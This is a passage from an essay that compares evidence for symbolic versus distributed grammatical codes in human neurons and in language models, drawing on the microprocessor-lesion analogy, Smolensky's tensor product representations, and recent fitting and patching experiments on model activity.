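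Such evidence can show that a region matters for speech. But it can't distinguish a local code for grammar from a distributed one, and neither can the averaged signal from a large electrode. A current that disrupts every cell at a site will impair agreement whether a few of those cells encode number or all of them carry a little information about it. Many failures are also too general to be informative. If a patient stops talking, the current may have disrupted grammar, word finding or control of the mouth. A more revealing result would be a patient who still spoke fluently but completed "The keys to the cabinet" with "rattles" instead of "rattle".

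In mice, researchers can make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off. No published study of grammar appears to have switched single, chosen neurons in people. Patching can't be done in people, because an experimenter can't copy the state of a patient's brain from one sentence to another. The cells that Cai and colleagues found may well help speakers build sentences, but the only evidence so far is that their activity varies with grammar.

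### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even if researchers could switch single neurons on and off, the results might not show whether a grammatical code is used. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They could record and disable each of its 3,510 transistors.

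They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed by some games but not others, and a group of these was needed only to start Donkey Kong. Each transistor in that group belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, which Donkey Kong happens to need and the other two games don't. A neuroscientist might call these Donkey Kong transistors, but their function isn't specific to that game.

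Recording was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rates with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly and clearly tuned to certain levels of brightness, much like neurons in the visual cortex, although none of them directly set the brightness. They suspect that the transistors' activity just differed between stages of the game. An experimenter could confuse embedding depth with word position in the same way.

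Methods that analyze whole populations did somewhat better. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some patterns closely followed real signals, including the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But this explained little about how the processor computes. Decoding grammatical number from a hundred neurons could likewise reveal a real signal without explaining how the brain gets from "keys" to "rattle".

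One objection to this comparison is that brains differ from chips in many ways, many of which Jonas and Kording list. Brains evolved rather than being designed. They are noisy, redundant and slower, but they do far more in parallel, and a neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. These differences matter most for the experiments with disabled transistors. About 44% of the chip's transistors were essential to every game, but a human brain rarely depends on any one cell. Disabling single neurons in people would therefore be more likely to miss cells that contribute to grammar than to make many cells seem essential.

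Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no noise, and experimenters have complete access to it. A method that fails on the chip needs some other justification before we trust it on a brain. Their warning is persuasive, but their three games were a poor experiment because starting each game involves many different operations. They acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural come closer to that ideal. Lakretz and colleagues used such sentences, along with access to every connection, to explain how their LSTM carried the subject's number to a distant verb.

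## Does a distributed code rule out symbolic grammar?

A distributed code can support grammatical rules as well as statistics. Even if no single neuron stands for "subject", a rule about subjects can apply to a pattern of activity across many neurons, as a few lines of arithmetic show. Researchers still disagree about the harder question of whether brains and language models actually have a symbolic grammar.

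### Why networks seemed to lack grammar

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols. In their example, as Nastase and colleagues present it, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by a structure, "X loves Y", in which any name can fill the variables X and Y. A network that only learns associations could learn one sentence without the other, so a theory built on such networks would still have to explain why people don't.

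On Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a network that does handle both sentences must contain structured symbols, so it merely implements a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call this the implementational position and contrast it with the eliminative position, the view that the success of neural networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind.

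Nastase and colleagues object that the fillers aren't interchangeable, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is normal and "Pancakes love Tyler" is not. I don't think this refutes the argument, because a listener has to work out who is supposed to love whom before finding the second sentence odd.

Two kinds of observation would count against the implementational position. One is a network that handles every recombination of familiar words although nobody can break its activity down into words and roles. The other is a network whose departures from exact symbols affect its behaviour in regular ways, because an implementation shouldn't change what the program computes.

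### Multiplying words by roles

At a conference in 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent structured symbols in a network, which he developed in a 1990 paper. The method has to distinguish sentences such as "dog bites cat" and "cat bites dog", which use the same words in different roles. Suppose dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), ignoring the verb because it is the same in both sentences. If a network represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, both sentences are (1, 1).

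Smolensky's method gives each role a vector too, here subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result is a grid:

(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad; bc, bd),

where the semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row. Adding the grids for the two nouns gives

dog bites cat: (1, 0; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 0, 1) = (1, 0; 0, 1)

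cat bites dog: (0, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 0) = (0, 1; 1, 0).

The sentences now differ. A later layer can find the subject of the first one by multiplying each row by the subject vector, number by number, and adding up the products. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for "dog".

This code is local. The top-left unit, for example, is active only when the dog is the subject. Now rotate the role vectors by 45 degrees, so that subject = (0.71, 0.71) and object = (−0.71, 0.71):

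dog bites cat: (0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71)

cat bites dog: (−0.71, 0.71; 0.71, 0.71).

Every unit is now active in both sentences, and every unit responds to both roles. The top-right unit is 0.71 whichever role the dog has. The top-left unit changes sign between these two sentences, but it is 0 for both "dog bites dog" and "cat bites cat", so it can't mark the subject either. The subject can still be read exactly. Multiplying the rows of the first grid by the new subject vector gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, which is "dog" again.

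The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8), reading "dog bites cat" with the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is dog plus 0.6 times cat. Reading it with (1, −0.75) instead gives only dog. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. When there are more roles than dimensions, as in superposition, the readout is only approximate.

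### Two separate questions

We can also rotate the word vectors in the simple sum, making dog = (0.71, 0.71) and cat = (−0.71, 0.71). That gives four codes:

| | Words added together | Words multiplied by roles, then added |
|---|---|---|
| Local | (1, 1) for both sentences | (1, 0; 0, 1) and (0, 1; 1, 0) |
| Distributed | (0, 1.41) for both sentences | (0.71, 0.71; −0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71; 0.71, 0.71) |

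Rotating a neural code changes which units carry the information, but not which sentences have different representations. Finding that a code is distributed therefore doesn't show whether it encodes roles, such as who bit whom. Finding a local code doesn't show this either, since a brain could have a cell that responds only to "dog" and still not encode whether the dog bit or was bitten.

A code that distinguishes the two sentences is also not necessarily symbolic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. A network could memorise one pattern for "dog as subject" and an unrelated pattern for "dog as object". Learning "cat as subject" would then not help it represent "cat as object". In a symbolic code, a word keeps the same vector in every role, so the network can represent combinations that were not in its training data. The unrelated patterns could each use one unit or thousands, so this difference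 doesn't depend on the number of units either. To test for a symbolic code, researchers have to check whether the same word and role vectors also predict the activity for new word-role pairs.

### Fitting the equation to language models

Zhang and McCoy tested how well tensor products describe the activity of real models. Their sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student", with five verbs and 77 occupations that could each be subject or object, which makes 29,645 combinations. They used three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for tasks such as search. In the language models they took the activity at the final full stop, the first point at which a left-to-right model has read the whole sentence.

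They then fitted the equation

ĥ = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃) + b,

where each f is a word's vector and each r is the vector for subject, verb or object. W and b turn the grid into a list as long as the model's own activity. Training adjusted all of these to fit 80% of the sentences. After that, the equation could predict the activity for a new sentence from its three words and their roles, without running the model. It explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models and 64–74% in the language models.

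A good fit is only modest evidence for symbols, because a list of 159 separate vectors, one for each pairing of a word and a role, could fit these sentences just as well. Zhang and McCoy ran a more informative test, in which they fitted the equation to sentences that never used seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects. For the embedding models, the equation still explained an average of 95% of the variance in sentences with one of these missing pairings, compared with 97% in other new sentences. The nouns apparently contribute in much the same way in both roles.

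Zhang and McCoy also use the equation to explain why other methods work. In the rotated example, the weights (0.71, 0.71; 0, 0) give exactly 1 when the dog is the subject and 0 otherwise, so they form a linear probe without any training. To build such a probe for a real model, they undo W, read out a role as above, and compare the result with each word's vector. In Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject correctly in 99.7% of sentences, and a trained probe did so in 99.9%. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. The subject and object probes use the same word vectors, so they are two readings of one code.

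The same weights, with negative results set to zero, make a sparse-autoencoder feature for "dog as subject". Zhang and McCoy built one feature for each word-role pairing and checked how often it was stronger in a sentence with that pairing than in one without. The average was 95–100%, compared with 73–98% for features from ordinary autoencoders trained without labels. If they are right, a list of thousands of features can hide a simple structure, since "dog as subject" and "dog as object" look like two unrelated entries.

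The built features also reconstructed the activity well, but this adds little evidence. In Qwen3-8B they recovered 99% of the variance, although the equation used to build them explains only 71%. The extra accuracy presumably comes from letting each feature take any strength, while in the equation a pairing is either present or absent.

Zhang and McCoy used patching to test whether the models use this structure. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Ordinary patching copies activity from a second run with "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy instead used their equation to compute the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", then added that difference to the original activity. This had almost the same effects as ordinary patching across all layers and positions in the three language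 models, with correlations above 0.999.

### Grammatical roles or positions in a list

In all of Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is the second word and the object is the sixth. Their "subject" vector could therefore just as well encode "second word". In that case, the vectors would represent a list with numbered places, which is a symbolic structure but not grammar.

McCoy and colleagues used passives, subordinate clauses and joined clauses to separate syntactic role from word position. They fitted the equation to the activity of seven language models at the sentence's final full stop, once with syntactic roles and once with roles that only count a word's place from the left and from the right. The position roles fitted much better. They conclude that the activity at the full stop mainly records word order. Their measure partly favours that conclusion, because they scored each fit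 by whether a separate network could rebuild the exact string of words from it, but they report that follow-up analyses supported the same conclusion.

The results were different when a model had to use grammar. The team had GPT-OSS-20B turn active sentences into passives, turn statements into questions, and put past-tense sentences into the present, which also requires subject-verb agreement. This time they replaced the model's activity in all 25 layers, for every input word that varied between examples, with the output of their equation. With roles such as "adjective of the object", the model did almost as well as with its own activity, and better than with roles based only on position. The same was true for arithmetic, logic and computer code, where the largest loss was 2.4 percentage points.

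They could also edit one part of a sentence. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98.0% of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. In the relative clause example, the verb inside the clause also changed from singular to plural to match its new noun. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

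I think this is the strongest evidence so far for something like symbolic grammar in a language model. The researchers fitted their equation to the activity rather than to the behaviour they later changed, so they had less opportunity than users of distributed alignment search to produce a large effect through training. The code is also clearly distributed, since each edit changes every number in the activity by a small, calculated amount. To move a word to a new role, the team also had to edit the activity at many other words, whereas swapping one word for another worked nearly as well when they edited the activity at that word alone.

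The match was imperfect, with an average success rate of 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit in six tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore reject both the eliminative and the implementational position in favour of limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approach a symbol system without ever quite becoming one. Their most curious result fits this view. They trained a network to rebuild complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop, and it got 71% right. When they gave it the equation's cleaner version of that activity instead, it got 96% right.

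What the equation leaves out could be noise, as this result suggests, or information the model uses for something other than repeating a sentence. The limitivist position requires both the match and the departures to be real, so it would fail if the equation did no better than guessing on new pairings of words and roles. McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they fitted the equation. It still did clearly better than guessing on sentences with those pairings for all seven language models, except for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

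Networks with symbolic codes should also be good at using known words in new roles, but often they aren't. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce orderly vectors only for the combinations of words and roles in the training data. If so, the network falls short of the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols to explain, even where its activity fits the equation.

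### Conventions instead of rules

Nastase and colleagues argue that the success of language models calls for new theories, and that refining symbolic ones further won't explain how language arises from a population of neurons. They accept that a speaker reliably makes the verb agree with "keys" after "the keys to the cabinet," but they call what the speaker has learned a convention. In their terms, a rule is a compact symbolic statement that extends beyond experience, while a convention is a complex regularity that people learn from experience and apply to cases close to it.

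Their best examples are patterns that are only partly regular. "He made her" can be followed by "happy", "sad" or "worried", but "he drove her" can be followed by "crazy" or "bananas" and not by "sad". The choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her" depends on the length of the phrases, whether the recipient is a person, the verb, and what the conversation was about. A symbolic grammar can include such facts only as exceptions or in separate components. A language model learns them the same way it learns agreement.

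Nastase and colleagues also reject the implementational position, which holds that a network merely implements a grammar. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. On the implementational position, a network and a grammar differ only in the physical parts. Nastase and colleagues argue that the two also differ in goal, because the model learns to predict text and not to find rules, and in procedure, because it transforms vectors and never handles discrete symbols.

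The first half of this reply is weak, since a system can learn a rule because the rule helps it predict. The second half is stronger. McCoy and colleagues describe the form of a model's activity, but they say they don't explain how the model produces it. Their account covers roles in the activity but not rules that operate on those roles. So the activity could have symbolic structure, as they argue, while the steps between layers look nothing like a grammar.

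Nastase and colleagues cite brain scans in which phrase length affected the whole language network, and the same areas also responded to meaning. They also cite about 100 hours of recorded conversation in which embeddings predicted brain activity far better than labels such as "noun" and "verb". This is weaker evidence against symbolic grammar than it seems, because an embedding has hundreds of numbers that include most of the information in the labels. Embeddings should therefore predict better even if the brain has word classes. A fairer test would measure whether adding the labels to the embeddings improves the prediction.

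They admit that some evidence seems to conflict with their view, such as concept cells and brain damage that impairs one ability and spares others. They hope that language models with sparser activity and a brain-like spatial layout will reconcile the two. Another difficulty may be that Cai and colleagues found little overlap between the cells that encode syntax and those that encode meaning.

A more direct test would measure whether agreement becomes less accurate as nouns and structures become less like those a speaker or model has encountered. A rule about plural subjects should apply equally to "the keys", "the pancakes" and "the blicks", whereas a convention should weaken with unfamiliar sentences. Constant accuracy would therefore count against conventions, and a steady decline would count against rules unless memory limits explained it. Researchers would have to define similarity in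 advance. Otherwise, anyone could explain a success on a strange sentence by saying it was similar enough to familiar ones.

### Grammar in the timing of spikes

Both camps usually describe a network's state as a list of activity levels. In his ROSE model (representation, operation, structure, encoding), Elliot Murphy proposes that syntax in the brain also depends on timing, in particular on how spikes line up with slower rhythms. As *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces* (2025) describes the model, spikes that encode basic features occur at certain phases, or points in the cycle, of a fast gamma rhythm, which encodes morphemes. The strength of the gamma rhythm depends on the phase of a slower theta rhythm, which encodes words. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production* (2026) adds that the model assigns different rhythms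 to the content of individual items and to the structure that joins them.

A simplified case, which is not Murphy's own, shows what firing rates could miss. Suppose a "dog" cell and a "cat" cell each fire three spikes per theta cycle, and a cell fires early in the cycle if its word is the subject and late if it is the object:

| | Dog cell, early | Dog cell, late | Cat cell, early | Cat cell, late |
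|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites cat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat bites dog | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An experimenter who counts spikes over the whole cycle gets three from each cell in both sentences and concludes that the cells encode words without roles. Dividing the table's entries by three gives exactly the grids for the two sentences in Smolensky's code, with phase in place of the role vector. So an account based on timing can be just as symbolic as one based on firing rates, and it could use a few cells or many.

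Timing also has to distinguish between groupings. "Old men and women" can mean [old men] and women, or old [men and women], with the same words in the same order. According to *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces*, bracketing in ROSE would rely on the order of events in time, and there is no direct algebraic check that it keeps such groupings apart. Without such a check, the model may explain how the brain links items but not how it nests them.

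ROSE would be supported if grammatical roles or groupings in new sentences could be decoded better from spike counts and phases together than from counts alone. If phases added nothing in large recordings from language areas, or if disturbing the rhythms without changing firing rates didn't impair grammatical processing, that would count against it. Syllables arrive at roughly the rate of the theta rhythm, so a phase effect could also come from the sound. Playing the same recording of "old men and women" after two contexts that favor different groupings would control for this. Single-neuron experiments already record the spike times needed for such a test, but analyses of high-gamma power discard the phase.

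Text-based language models can't help much in determining whether the brain relies on rhythms for grammar. Nastase and colleagues list the models' lack of fine-grained timing and rhythms among the main differences between them and the brain. The models produce grammatical sentences without rhythms, so rhythms can't be necessary for grammar in general, though the brain might still depend on them.
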